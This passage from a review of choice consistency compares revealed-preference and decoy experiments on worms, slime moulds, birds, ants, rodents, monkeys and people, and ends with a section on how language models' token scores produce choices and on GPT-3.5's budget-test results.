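| Isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl | 6 and 4 | Isoamyl alcohol |
| Diacetyl and trimethylthiazole | 4 and 2.5 | Diacetyl |

The worm always follows the stronger response, but the strengths of its responses change from one pair of options to another. An animal with a simple nervous system can therefore choose inconsistently, even if its choices between foods look orderly.

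The experiment is weaker evidence of how common cycles are, because the researchers first looked through many pairs of smells for likely violations and then adjusted the doses until they found a combination that reliably produced a cycle. Summarising the wider evidence, Katzen and colleagues describe worms' choices between smells as generally transitive, with a considerable number of exceptions. They describe the results of a separate study, which added a third smell to a pair, in the same way.

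In pairwise tests by Arbuthnott and colleagues, male fruit flies ranked females from ten genetic lines without a cycle. Random choices would almost never produce such a ranking, so this test was far more demanding than the worms' seven budgets, although the result again describes the group rather than individual flies. Katzen and colleagues also list capuchin monkeys, cichlid fish and slime moulds among the organisms that have chosen transitively.

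Honeybees and grey jays have not always chosen consistently. *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) cites experiments by Sharoni Shafir on bees (1994) and Thomas Waite on jays (2001) in which both species violated the weak and strong versions of transitivity. The options in each experiment differed in two ways. Waite's jays, for example, chose between one, two and three raisins, with the larger numbers placed deeper inside a tube.

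A violation of strong stochastic transitivity alone is poor evidence against maximising. Bateson and colleagues describe a 1997 model by Alasdair Houston in which an animal tries to gain food as quickly as possible but sometimes picks the wrong option. An option's value depends on what else is available, as it does for the winter forager, and on how often the animal will choose each item. The animal can therefore violate the strong version. A full cycle, like the one in the worms, needs a different explanation.

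### Adding a third option

Experimenters can also add a third option and see whether it changes the animal's preference between the first two. Bateson and colleagues used a design from research on shoppers. Each of the first two options has one advantage over the other. The third, called the decoy, is worse than one of them (the target) in every respect but worse than the other (the competitor) in only one. People who see the decoy tend to move towards the target.

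The researchers offered 16 wild rufous hummingbirds artificial flowers that differed in how much nectar they held and how much sugar it contained. Each flower was a small well of sugar solution with a coloured ring around it, and the birds learned which colour marked which nectar. Every bird did one treatment with two kinds of flower and one with three. The table gives each kind of flower's share of the last 100 visits in each treatment, averaged over all birds, next to the share the constant-ratio rule predicts.

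| Flower | Nectar | Share of visits, two kinds | Predicted share, three kinds | Actual share, three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 µl, 40% sugar | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Competitor | 45 µl, 30% sugar | 59% | 49% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 µl, 35% sugar | – | 17% | 17% |

Excluding visits to the decoy, the competitor's share rose from 59 to 66 per cent, a statistically significant change (P = 0.039). The birds therefore broke the constant-ratio rule on average, but in the opposite direction from people, because the decoy raised the competitor's share instead of lowering it. They still ranked the three flowers by how quickly each supplied energy.

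Bateson and colleagues also report that seven birds violated regularity: six visited the competitor more often when the decoy was present, and one visited the target more often. The increases were small, the largest being from 45 visits in 100 to 54. A bird whose preference had not changed would show a rise at least that large about one time in ten, so none of the seven results is convincing alone. On average, each original flower's share of visits fell, as regularity requires.

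The evidence that the ratio changed is stronger, but the change need not mean that the birds lacked stable preferences. The decoy's volume was close to the target's and far from the competitor's. A bird that wanted a small drink on some visits and a large one on others would visit the decoy mostly in place of the target, just as a second dish of insects draws visits from the first dish and not from the seeds. The researchers similarly suggest that the birds paid attention mainly to volume, but they point out that this cannot explain the seven increases. Each treatment also used new colours, and no bird did the two-flower treatment twice, so we do not know how much a bird's preferences would have changed just from learning the flowers again.

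In *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds* (2003), Bateson and colleagues again used flowers that differed in volume and concentration, but this time their results were similar to those from people. An earlier experiment by Hurly and Oseen, described in the 2002 paper, used flowers that differed in how much their nectar varied. All four birds tested both with and without a third kind of flower chose the flower with intermediate variation more often when the third kind was present, which violates regularity.

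Starlings have been more consistent. Bateson (2002) offered them constant, slightly variable and highly variable amounts of food, and found no overall violation of transitivity or regularity. But the birds preferred their favourite over their second choice more strongly when all three options were available than when only those two were, so they too broke the constant-ratio rule.

The largest effect comes from the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with no brain that spreads towards food and avoids light. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) asked whether comparing options results from how brains work or is a more general feature of living things. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, they offered it a food with 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and one with 5 per cent in bright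 light, and it chose each equally often. After they added a food with 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark, about 80 per cent of the slime moulds chose the 3 per cent food and about 20 per cent chose the 5 per cent food.

Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports the change in slime moulds that researchers had starved, and describes the first food as already the favourite. In either case, adding a poor third food made an existing option more popular.

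Pooling the choices of different individuals does not easily explain this violation. If every slime mould had its own fixed ranking of the foods, any that chose the 3 per cent food from three would also choose it over the 5 per cent food when offered only those two. Adding a third food could therefore never increase the number that chose the 3 per cent food, however much their rankings differed. If the groups offered the two menus were alike, at least some individuals must have lacked a fixed ranking.

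Hemingway (2021) adds frogs and fish to the species that have responded to decoys, and notes that researchers still know little about which conditions produce the effect. The number of attributes on which the options differ may matter. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould behaviour, reports that the organism consistently chooses the better of two options when they differ in only one attribute, such as temperature or food concentration. The violations in bees, jays and slime moulds all came from options that differed in two attributes.

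### How comparison produces violations

Biologists explain many of these results by comparative evaluation, in which an animal values an option relative to the others on offer. Bateson and colleagues illustrate this with a rule under which the animal ranks the flowers separately by concentration and by volume, adds each flower's two ranks, and chooses the flower with the lowest total.

| Flower | Ranks with two kinds (concentration + volume) | Ranks with three kinds (concentration + volume) |
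|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Competitor | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Decoy | – | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The target and the competitor tie when they are the only two kinds of flower. Adding a decoy with a concentration between theirs pushes the competitor into third place on concentration, so the target wins even though neither of the original flowers has changed. This ranking rule explains the usual human response to a decoy, but not the 2002 experiment, in which the birds' preferences shifted in the opposite direction.

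A different comparison can produce a cycle like the ones Waite looked for. Suppose a tube holds one raisin near its mouth, two deeper in and three deeper still, and a jay chooses between two of these options at a time. The jay makes only two comparisons, one of depth and one of number, and takes the nearer option unless the deeper one has at least two more raisins. It therefore takes one raisin over two and two over three, but three over one.

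Rules like these weaken the inference that simple animals will choose consistently. An animal that compares options, like one that gives each option a single value, does not need a separate response for every pair. It can choose between foods it has never seen together by comparing their sizes and distances. Bateson and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that comparing amounts with amounts and distances with distances is easier than combining an amount and a distance into a single value. If he was right, the simplest available rule will often be inconsistent. Stanovich could reply that comparison is itself a kind of sensitivity to context, but he would then have to credit a brainless cell with the sort of complexity he uses to explain human inconsistency.

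When the bacteria differed in density, a worm could respond to the balance between two streams, and its average choices were orderly. Its average choices were not orderly when smells interfered with each other in the same neuron. The size of the nervous system does not explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases.

### Hunger as a cause of apparent violations

In 2004 the zoologists Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik gave the most important reply to the decoy experiments. Researchers can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them repeatedly. If the decoy is a poor option, an animal that keeps trying it will eat less during the experiment. It may then be hungrier when it chooses than it would be without the decoy, and hunger may change what it prefers. Adding the decoy would then change the animal's preference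 between the other options, even though its preferences at any given level of hunger had stayed the same.

The three researchers tested this with starlings. Adding an inferior option changed the birds' choices when it also changed how hungry they were. When the researchers removed the difference in hunger, the effect disappeared. The starlings had consistent preferences that depended on their hunger.

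Hunger might account for the hummingbirds' choices, because the decoy supplied energy more slowly than the other flowers. Combining the visits in the earlier table with the paper's estimates of energy gain gives an average rate of gain roughly 5 per cent lower with three kinds of flower than with two, so the birds may have been slightly hungrier. But they lived in the wild, returned about every ten minutes and could visit as many flowers as they liked, so they could easily have made up the difference. A change in energy state could still mimic the effect of comparing options. *Individual differences in decision making by foraging hummingbirds* describes a later experiment in which researchers tested these two explanations against each other by adding a decoy to a pair of options.

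Hunger is a less plausible explanation for the slime moulds, because each one chooses once, after a fixed period of starvation, and has not had a series of poor meals before choosing. The same applies to worms that follow a smell across a dish, as long as the researchers feed them all alike beforehand. The starling experiment therefore casts doubt on decoy effects that follow long training, but little doubt on those found in shorter experiments.

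It also affects how species can be fairly compared. A bird that must earn its meals in the experiment will face each menu in a different state of hunger, whereas a person answering a questionnaire about beer and batteries will not become hungrier or thirstier because of a bad option on the page. Comparing the number of violations in the two experiments without accounting for this difference would therefore be unfair.

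### Ant colonies and single ants

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities, and when their nest breaks, the colony must choose a new one. In 2011 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt offered colonies and single ants two nests, each with one advantage over the other, and then added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the first two. The decoy changed the preferences of single ants but not those of colonies.

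The likely reason is that most ants in a colony never compare nests. A scout that finds a good nest recruits others to it sooner than a scout that finds a poor one, and the colony moves when enough ants have gathered at one place. Most scouts visit only one nest, so the strength of their response depends only on that nest, and the colony behaves as if each nest had a single value. A lone ant has to visit all the nests itself, so it can compare them, and the decoy can affect its choice.

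Colonies chose more consistently than individual ants, even though a colony is more complex by any ordinary measure, since it contains many ants and a system of communication between them. This counts against the view that inconsistency grows with complexity. Consistency depended on whether information about one nest could affect the evaluation of another. The result also counts against Ross's suggestion that social life unsettles preferences, at least if we treat the colony as the agent. He could fairly answer that the ants have nearly identical interests, and that he was thinking of animals that have to bargain.

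Collective decisions are not always consistent, however. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* contrasts the ants, which satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives in some situations, with the slime mould, which violates it and whose parts also decide together. The paper identifies positive feedback as the central shortcut in such decisions. Group members that choose an option attract others to it, so a small early advantage can grow into a large one. If a third option initially draws attention away from one of the others, feedback could amplify that small loss enough to stop the group from choosing that option.

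### Prices for rats, pigeons and monkeys

John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green began giving laboratory animals budgets in the 1970s. In one experiment, a rat had a fixed number of lever presses each day. One lever supplied root beer and another a different soft drink. The researchers then raised the price of one drink by reducing how much the rat received per press, and gave the rat just enough extra presses to obtain the same amounts of both drinks as before.

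This change gives a clean test of GARP. The new budget line passes through the rat's old bundle. At the old prices, any bundle on that line with more of the drink that became relatively more expensive would have left part of the rat's budget unspent. A rat that now buys such a bundle contradicts its earlier choice. Rats generally bought more of the drink that had become relatively cheaper, as consistency requires. The researchers found a similar response in pigeons that pecked keys for grain. When they reduced the grain earned per peck and made up the loss with free grain, the pigeons pecked less.

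A single test of this kind is not very powerful, because a rat that chooses at random will buy more of the cheaper drink half the time if the old bundle lies at the middle of the new line. The researchers measured each animal's purchases over many days, which reduces the effect of daily variation. But this raises Becker's problem again, because averages of random choices also respond to prices. An individual's average is easier to interpret than a group's because it doesn't mix different animals' tastes, but it can still hide inconsistencies from one day to the next.

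The size of the price response again helps distinguish consistent choice from random choice. If an animal spent half its budget on each good regardless of price, a 1 per cent fall in the price of a good would increase its purchases by about 1 per cent. Katzen and colleagues note that rats respond less than this when the goods are essentials such as food pellets and water. Rats in Kagel's experiments substituted one soft drink for another much more readily than food for water. Their need for both food and water would explain this difference, which random choice does not.

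In a 2006 study, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for food and applied revealed-preference tests to their choices. When the researchers changed prices and adjusted the monkeys' budgets, as in the rat experiment, the monkeys bought more of the cheaper food and satisfied GARP. But when offered gambles, the same colony favoured an experimenter who showed a small amount and sometimes added to it over one who showed a larger amount and sometimes took some away, though both gave the same amount on average. The monkeys were responding to how the food was presented, since the amounts they received gave them no reason to favour either experimenter.

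In 2017 Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz gave rhesus monkeys repeated choices between bundles of two drinks. They found which combinations each monkey was indifferent between and used these to predict choices they had not yet observed. The monkeys' preferences were transitive and held when the number of options changed. This is better evidence for a consistency model than the worm study, because each set of choices came from a single animal, but it comes from a species with a large and complicated brain.

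### What would settle the question

The experiments differ so much that a simple count of passes and failures would mean little.

| Species | Test | Whose choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | GARP, seven budgets of two foods | Averages of groups, 203 worms | No violations |
| Nematode | Pairs of smells | Groups | Mostly transitive; a reliable cycle at selected doses |
| Slime mould | Pairs and an added food | Shares of a group | Transitive; a poor third food raised one option's share to about 80% |
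| Fruit fly | Pairs from ten lines of females | Group | Transitive |
| Honeybee, grey jay | Pairs that differ in two attributes | Individuals | Violations of weak and strong transitivity |
| Hummingbird | Added flower | 16 individuals | Competitor's relative share rose from 59% to 66%; no average violation of regularity |
| Starling | Added option | Individuals | Decoy effect disappeared when hunger was equal |
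| *Temnothorax* ant | Added nest | Single ants and whole colonies | Single ants changed their preference; colonies did not |
| Rat, pigeon | Price change with adjusted income | Individuals, averaged over days | Moved towards the cheaper option |
| Capuchin | GARP after a price change | Individuals | Consistent over prices; affected by how gambles were presented |
| Rhesus monkey | Bundles of two drinks, with added options | Individuals, repeated choices | Transitive and largely unaffected by added options |

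Nothing in the table suggests that consistency falls steadily as nervous systems get larger. But the table cannot rule out such a trend, because nobody has given the same demanding test to individuals of several species.

A better experiment would give each animal all 11 budgets from the stricter test, in random order, and repeat each budget several times. The repeats would show how much an animal's choices vary when nothing has changed, which neither the worm study nor the hummingbird study could measure. Every animal would be equally hungry before each choice. Researchers would then compare each individual's efficiency index with those of random choosers built from its own purchases, so that a pass meant about the same thing for a worm, a bee, a starling and a rat. People could take the same test with drinks they had to consume.

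The practical difficulty with worms is that they get full. Katzen and colleagues gave each worm a single 12-minute session, partly so that its appetite would not change. The researchers would have to spread eleven sessions over several days, and they would first need to train the worms on both foods because experience changes their preferences.

A second stage would add a decoy to some of the menus. Half the animals would face options that differed in one attribute and half would face options that differed in two, with the total amount of food equal across menus. If hunger causes the violations, they should disappear. If comparison causes them, they should remain even in the simplest species, mostly when the options differ in two attributes. Stanovich's account predicts that violations will become more frequent from worms to bees to rats, even when hunger, the number of attributes and the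 difficulty of the test are the same.

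## Whether people choose less consistently than animals

Economists have usually given people harder budget tests than rats, pigeons or worms have faced, and have scored each person separately. People in these experiments chose far more consistently than random choosers would have, although many violated GARP at least once.

### Budgets of food, risk and generosity

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, tested 31 second-graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth-graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates (about 21) in Oregon. Each participant got an 11-page booklet. Each page listed three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice, all from the same budget line, so nobody had to do arithmetic. Participants circled their favourite combination on each page, could revise their choices, and then received what they had circled on one of the pages.

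Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, studied risk by having 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley divide tokens between two accounts on each of 50 budget lines. Participants knew that the computer would pay out only one account. They could avoid all risk by putting the same number in both, or take a risk by putting more in the cheaper one. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an online version with 25 budget lines for 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel.

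In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) studied generosity by having 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. A token might be worth three times as much to the giver as to the recipient, or the reverse, so the price of giving varied between budgets.

| Participants | Budgets | People with no violations | Random choosers with no violations | Mean efficiency index, people | Mean efficiency index, random choosers |
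|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 children aged about 7 | 11 | 26% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 42 children aged about 11 | 11 | 62% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 55 undergraduates | 11 | 65% | 2% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 93 Berkeley students and staff | 50 | – | 0% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1,182 Dutch adults | 25 | 23% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 142 students giving money | 8 | 91% | 22% | – | – |
| 34 students giving money | 11 | 85% | 5% | – | – |

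The random choosers in the first three rows drew from participants' actual choices, while those in the other rows picked points uniformly at random along each budget line.

People's violations were often slight. Of the 18 students who broke one of the revealed-preference axioms when giving money, only three had an efficiency index below 0.95. In the Berkeley experiment, 60 of the 93 participants had an index above 0.95, compared with none of 25,000 simulated random choosers.

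The number of budgets greatly affects these comparisons. Choi and colleagues simulated shorter versions of the Berkeley experiment and reported that 20.2 per cent of random choosers would pass GARP with 10 budgets and 4.3 per cent with 25. In the appendix to the Dutch study, however, every random chooser failed with 25. The Dutch result is easier to believe. Ten budgets make 45 pairs and 25 budgets make 300. If a fifth of random choosers pass with 45 pairs, and the pairs are independent, only about 1 in 40,000 should pass with 300. The pairs share choices, so they are not quite independent, but that is unlikely to raise the figure to 4 per cent.

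People can score well on consistency tests without thinking hard. In the giving experiment, 40 people kept everything, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever could get more for them. Anyone who sticks to one of these rules passes GARP automatically, so 43 per cent of the participants were certain to pass. Harbaugh and colleagues had the same problem when they first tried their test on graduate students and faculty in economics. Most of these participants chose as much as they could of one good, and said afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They had cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they wanted.

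People can also follow a consistent rule that is foolish. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put every point in the blue account would score 1, even though the red account was often cheaper and just as likely to pay. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped, and scoring all the choices together. Someone who cares only about the money should not mind which account is which. The mean index fell from 0.881 to 0.733, partly because twice as many choices leave more room for contradictions.

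Ordinary shopping would be a more natural test, but Harbaugh and colleagues point out that market prices usually vary too little to reveal many inconsistencies. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) scores 1,055 consumers on both their monthly supermarket purchases and their experimental choices between two accounts.

### Cycles in human choices

Experiments with two goods provide no separate test of transitivity, so the best-known evidence about cycles comes from gambles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people choose in consistent and predictable cycles under certain conditions. Across his series of gambles, the chance of winning rose and the prize fell in small steps, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in the chance of winning will take the bigger prize when choosing between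 neighbours in the series, but the better chance when choosing between the two ends. The same kind of rule makes a jay's choices between raisins cycle.

Tversky picked eight of 18 students for the full experiment because they had shown signs of choosing in cycles in a first session. So his results, like the worms' cycle between smells, don't show how common cycles are.

In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Their main objection is that someone whose preferences are transitive on every trial can still show a cycle in their majority choices if their ranking changes between trials. For three options, changing rankings can account for any frequencies of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A that add up to between 1 and 2. They found that many of the datasets met this condition.

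The test they prefer is fairly easy to pass with only three options. It requires the three frequencies to total between 1 and 2, and frequencies drawn at random between 0 and 1 would do so two-thirds of the time. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people have transitive preferences, though it undermines the claim that they do not. Tests with more options are stricter.

Later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have found few people who closely follow the pattern he found. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals who predictably violated the weak version of transitivity. They fitted a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time, and it described most people's choices very well. Both conclusions could be right, because a person with shifting but transitive rankings can violate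 the weak version. But if the cycles usually run in the direction that a comparison rule predicts, anyone who explains them by shifting rankings must also explain why the rankings shift in those proportions.

The same doubt applies to the honeybees and grey jays, whose choices also violated the weak version. If we accept shifting preferences as an excuse for people, we have to accept it for these animals too, and then the evidence on cycles shows no clear difference between people and these animals.

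### Decoys for shoppers

The best-known human violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives comes from decoys. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that a larger share of people chose a target product when the options also included a decoy that was clearly worse than it. Fixed differences in taste between people cannot explain this violation of regularity, for the same reason that they could not explain the slime mould's choices.

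Researchers have replicated the finding many times, mostly with products described by numbers, such as a price and a quality score. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph in place of a score. It is easy to notice that one product beats another on both attributes when they are given as numbers, but not when comparing two drinks by taste.

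This limit matters for comparisons with animals, which have to taste or see their options. A person reading a table of scores and a hummingbird visiting flowers differ in how they learn about their options, as well as in their brains. If decoys mostly affect people who read numbers, a questionnaire will overestimate how often people would choose inconsistently if they had to learn about their options as a hummingbird does.

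### Whether the comparison is fair

The published GARP pass rates for worms and economics students measure different things, so they don't show that worms are more rational. The choices that researchers predicted for worms on 11 budgets passed at least 98 per cent of the time, whereas only 65 per cent of the Oregon undergraduates passed with 11 choice sets. But the worm predictions came from a curve fitted to group averages, while each undergraduate was tested on their own choices.

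Averaging can hide inconsistency even when all the choices come from one animal. Harbaugh and colleagues explain that the rats and pigeons typically spent about two weeks on each budget, by which time their consumption had settled. On the two budgets described earlier, a single pair of random choices violates GARP one time in nine. If an animal chose at random on ten days under each budget, and researchers compared only its two averages, they would find a violation about one time in 900.

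The rats and pigeons also faced fewer comparisons than people did. In a typical experiment, each animal faced one price change, and 87 per cent of the rats and 81 per cent of the pigeons bought less of the good that had become relatively more expensive. Harbaugh and colleagues call this test much less rigorous than the tests for people. If a rat had an 87 per cent chance of passing each such comparison, it would pass five in a row only about half the time.

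Occasional lapses have a similar effect. Someone who slips on 2 per cent of choices has an 18 per cent chance of slipping at least once in 10 choices, and a 64 per cent chance in 50. The efficiency index gives small slips less weight, but scores from tests of different lengths are still not comparable. The mean score for random choosers fell from 0.66 with 25 budgets to 0.60 with 50.

Animals usually get more practice than people. A rat has days to learn what each lever supplies, while the Dutch participants had two practice rounds and no feedback after their choices. Practice may matter for people too. The economist Daniel Millimet and a co-author ran a field experiment on experience of trading sports collectibles and concluded that market experience contributes significantly to rational choice. Participants in that market had nearly three fewer GARP violations on average, in a task unrelated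 to collectibles. Giving people less practice could therefore create a difference between species that training would remove. But over long training, an animal's tastes or hunger can change between budgets and make it look inconsistent.

Researchers avoid that problem with people by collecting all their choices in one sitting and paying for one at random, but this makes each choice worth little. In the Dutch experiment a point was worth €0.25 and the computer paid for one round in 25, so a careless choice that gave up 10 points would cost 10 cents on average. Animals, by contrast, get the result of every choice they make. Low stakes may explain some human violations. They may also distort comparisons between people, since Harbaugh and colleagues suspect that the undergraduates wanted the crisps and juice less than the children did.

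Verbal instructions can make people's choices more or less consistent. They spare people the trial and error that animals need, and they let people know that someone is studying their choices. That knowledge can produce perfect consistency, as it did in the economists who chose only one good. But a description can also suggest a comparison that the person would not otherwise have made, as in the decoy experiments.

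One early human experiment resembled the animal studies more closely. In 1973 Raymond Battalio and colleagues, including John Kagel, made large changes to the prices in a psychiatric hospital's shop and recorded what female patients bought. Between 5 and 50 per cent of the patients violated revealed preference, depending on how the researchers allowed for recording errors. Because that choice can change the violation rate tenfold, a moderate difference between two species tested in different laboratories is weak evidence that one chooses less consistently than the other.

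Of these problems, averaging and short tests make animals look more consistent than they are, while hunger and the need to learn the options by sampling make them look less consistent. The existing experiments therefore do not establish whether people choose less consistently than animals.

### Age, education and brain damage

Comparisons between people avoid many of these problems, because everyone in an experiment follows the same procedure. The seven-year-olds in Oregon made an average of 4.3 choices that contributed to a GARP violation, the eleven-year-olds 2.1 and the undergraduates 2.0. Random choosers made more than eight. Consistency improved a lot between ages 7 and 11 and hardly at all afterwards, though the researchers warn that a harder test might have shown a difference between the two older groups.

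In the Dutch experiment, Choi and colleagues also found differences among adults. The mean efficiency index was 2.6 percentage points lower for people with less education than for those with more, 3.3 points lower for people on low incomes than for those on high ones, 5.1 points lower for older people than for younger ones, and 2.4 points lower for women than for men. These gaps are small beside the 22-point gap between the average participant and a random chooser. Households also had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth for each additional standard deviation in the consistency score of the person who managed their finances. This association held after the researchers controlled for income and education, which suggests that the index measures something that lasts beyond the experiment, though it does not show that consistency made anyone richer.

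The evidence on numerical skill is weaker. Eleven-year-olds with better mathematics scores made slightly fewer violations, but the study had scores for only 37 children, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, can make people's choices less consistent. Katzen and colleagues cite a study that used the efficiency index to measure how much less consistent these patients' choices are.

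This pattern seems at first to contradict Stanovich. An eleven-year-old has a more complex mind than a seven-year-old, and education surely gives people more to consider when they decide. If complexity makes people inconsistent, age and education should both have made choices less consistent. The education gap is also evidence against his suggestion that automatic judgement favours consistency, but only weak evidence, because we can infer little from someone's schooling about how they made these particular choices.

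Stanovich can reasonably reply that his claim concerns how much context an agent represents, and budget experiments remove nearly all context. Participants see two accounts or two snacks, with no host to offend, favour to return or resolution to keep. Greater ability should then make choices more consistent, because it reduces careless errors and there is little context for a more complex mind to respond to. Stanovich already accepts that mental shortcuts and poor knowledge cause some violations.

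Choi and colleagues describe the same possibility mathematically. Suppose a person's utility from the amounts in the two accounts is

U(x₁, x₂; ω),

where ω stands for anything else that affects the person's preferences. If ω stays the same throughout the experiment, the choices satisfy GARP. If ω changes, they may violate it, even though the person maximises utility every time. Andreoni and Miller make a similar assumption about generosity. They expect preferences to be orderly in any fixed setting and to shift when the experimenter changes, for example, how anonymous the recipient is.

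Two of their budgets show how this could happen. In one, each of the giver's 60 tokens is worth 2 points if kept and 1 point if passed to the other person. In the other, each is worth 1 point if kept and 2 if passed. Suppose the giver likes the first recipient and passes 50 tokens, so the giver gets 20 points and the recipient gets 50. The second recipient has been rude, so the giver passes only 10 tokens, keeping 50 points and giving the recipient 20. Either division would have used only 45 of the 60 tokens under the other budget, so the choices violate GARP, with an efficiency index of 0.75. Someone who was always generous to pleasant people and mean to rude ones would still be consistent within each group. Andreoni and Miller prevented this kind of violation by keeping the recipients anonymous.

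The reply also applies to patients whose brain damage stops them from keeping a steady value for each option. They do not become simple agents in Stanovich's sense, because a simple agent's few values work properly. A similar explanation may apply to older people, if ageing makes errors more common without reducing the number of things they care about.

But if budget experiments leave out the context that makes people inconsistent, comparing rats and people on them cannot support his view either. He also needs a way to measure how much context someone represents that does not depend on their violations of consistency. Otherwise his account becomes as trivial as one that allows options to be redescribed without limit.

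### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could measure the effect of context directly by giving rats and people the same ten budgets in each of two settings. Both species would divide a fixed number of lever presses between two drinks, learn what each lever supplied by trying it, and drink what they earned. All participants would start equally thirsty, and nobody would explain the task. The drinks would be the same in both settings, but something else would differ, such as whether a companion was watching. The researchers would mix the settings in random order over several weeks, so that changes in taste affected both settings equally.

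Each participant would then make 20 choices. Each setting has 45 pairs of different budgets, so the two settings together have 90. Another 90 pairs combine a budget from the first setting with a different budget from the second. Every combination of budgets appears equally often in both sets of pairs, so ordinary errors should produce about as many contradictions within settings as between them. Extra contradictions between settings would show that the setting had changed the participant's preferences.

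Stanovich's account predicts that people will have more of these extra contradictions between settings than rats. It doesn't require them to have more within a setting, and they may well have fewer. Running the same experiment with seven-year-olds and adults would test his reply to the developmental evidence. If he is right, the adults should have fewer contradictions within settings than the children, but more extra ones between settings.

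The researchers would need to test several changes of setting, because a rat may notice a smell that a person misses and ignore a companion's disapproval that a person finds hard to bear. Specialists in each species would choose some of these changes before the experiment began. The researchers should also give a separate group of people the usual written instructions and pay them according to one randomly selected choice. Any difference between the two human groups would show how much of the apparent gap between species comes from the way economists test people.

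## Whether language models choose consistently

Language models avoid several problems that make animals and people hard to compare. They do not get hungry or full, and an experimenter can ask every question in a fresh session, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. With some models, the experimenter can also read the numbers that determine the choice.

### How a model turns scores into a choice

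A language model produces text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it computes a score for every token it could produce next. If an experimenter asks it to choose between two options and reply only with A or B, its choice depends on the scores of those two letters. It gives answer i with probability

p(i) = exp(v(i)/k) / (the sum of exp(v(j)/k) over all answers j),

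where v(i) is the score of answer i and k is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature near 0, the model nearly always gives the answer with the highest score. At a very high temperature, it gives all answers about equally often.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is the conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice that they trace to Daniel McFadden. In McFadden's version, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Economists have to infer the fixed part from people's choices, but researchers can read the scores directly from an open-weight model, because anyone can inspect its internal numbers.

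The formula is also the constant-ratio rule in different notation, with exp(v(i)/k) as the fixed positive value of option i. If the scores did not depend on the menu, the probabilistic version of independence of irrelevant alternatives would hold exactly. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

| Menu | Scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2, 1 | 73% | 27% | – |
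| A, B and C, same scores | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| A, B and C, higher score for B | 2, 2.5, 0 | 36% | 59% | 5% |

In the first two rows, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B. In the last row, it chooses B more often than A. It also chooses B more than twice as often as it did from the menu of two, so it violates regularity as well.

The formula allows the last row because the model computes its scores from the whole prompt, including the menu, so adding C can change the scores of A and B. The formula doesn't guarantee transitivity either. Scores within one prompt are numbers and cannot form a cycle, but researchers test transitivity by asking about A and B, B and C, and A and C in three separate prompts, and an option's score can differ between them.

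The model also scores the answer letters rather than the options they stand for, so position bias can affect the scores. Suppose an option gains 2 points for being listed first and 1 point for being the better option. The first answer then leads by 3 points if it is the better option and by 1 if it is the worse one, so at a low temperature the model picks the first answer in both orders. Half the difference between the two leads, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, recovers the better option's advantage. Buchanan and Foster use this correction in most of their tests.

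Position bias can look like intransitivity. If a model always picks the option listed first and the experimenter orders each pair at random, its choices among any three options form a cycle one time in four, the same rate as if it chose by coin toss.

### An early result on budgets

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues gave budget problems about risk, time, generosity and food to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Andrews reports that the mean efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments.

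Andrews accepts that the test had enough power for its purpose, so random choice is not a good explanation for the result. But each problem offered only two goods, there were relatively few budgets, and he expects richer problems to be more informative. Even with more budgets, a model that followed a fixed rule, such as spending half its money on each good, would still pass. The score of 0.997 therefore shows that GPT-3.5 answered this kind of question consistently, but it is little evidence of whether the model was weighing one good against the other.

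Language models have been less consistent on other questions. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on language models in 2026 and found widespread violations, although models that produced more reasoning before answering did substantially better.

### Cycles among 500 outcomes

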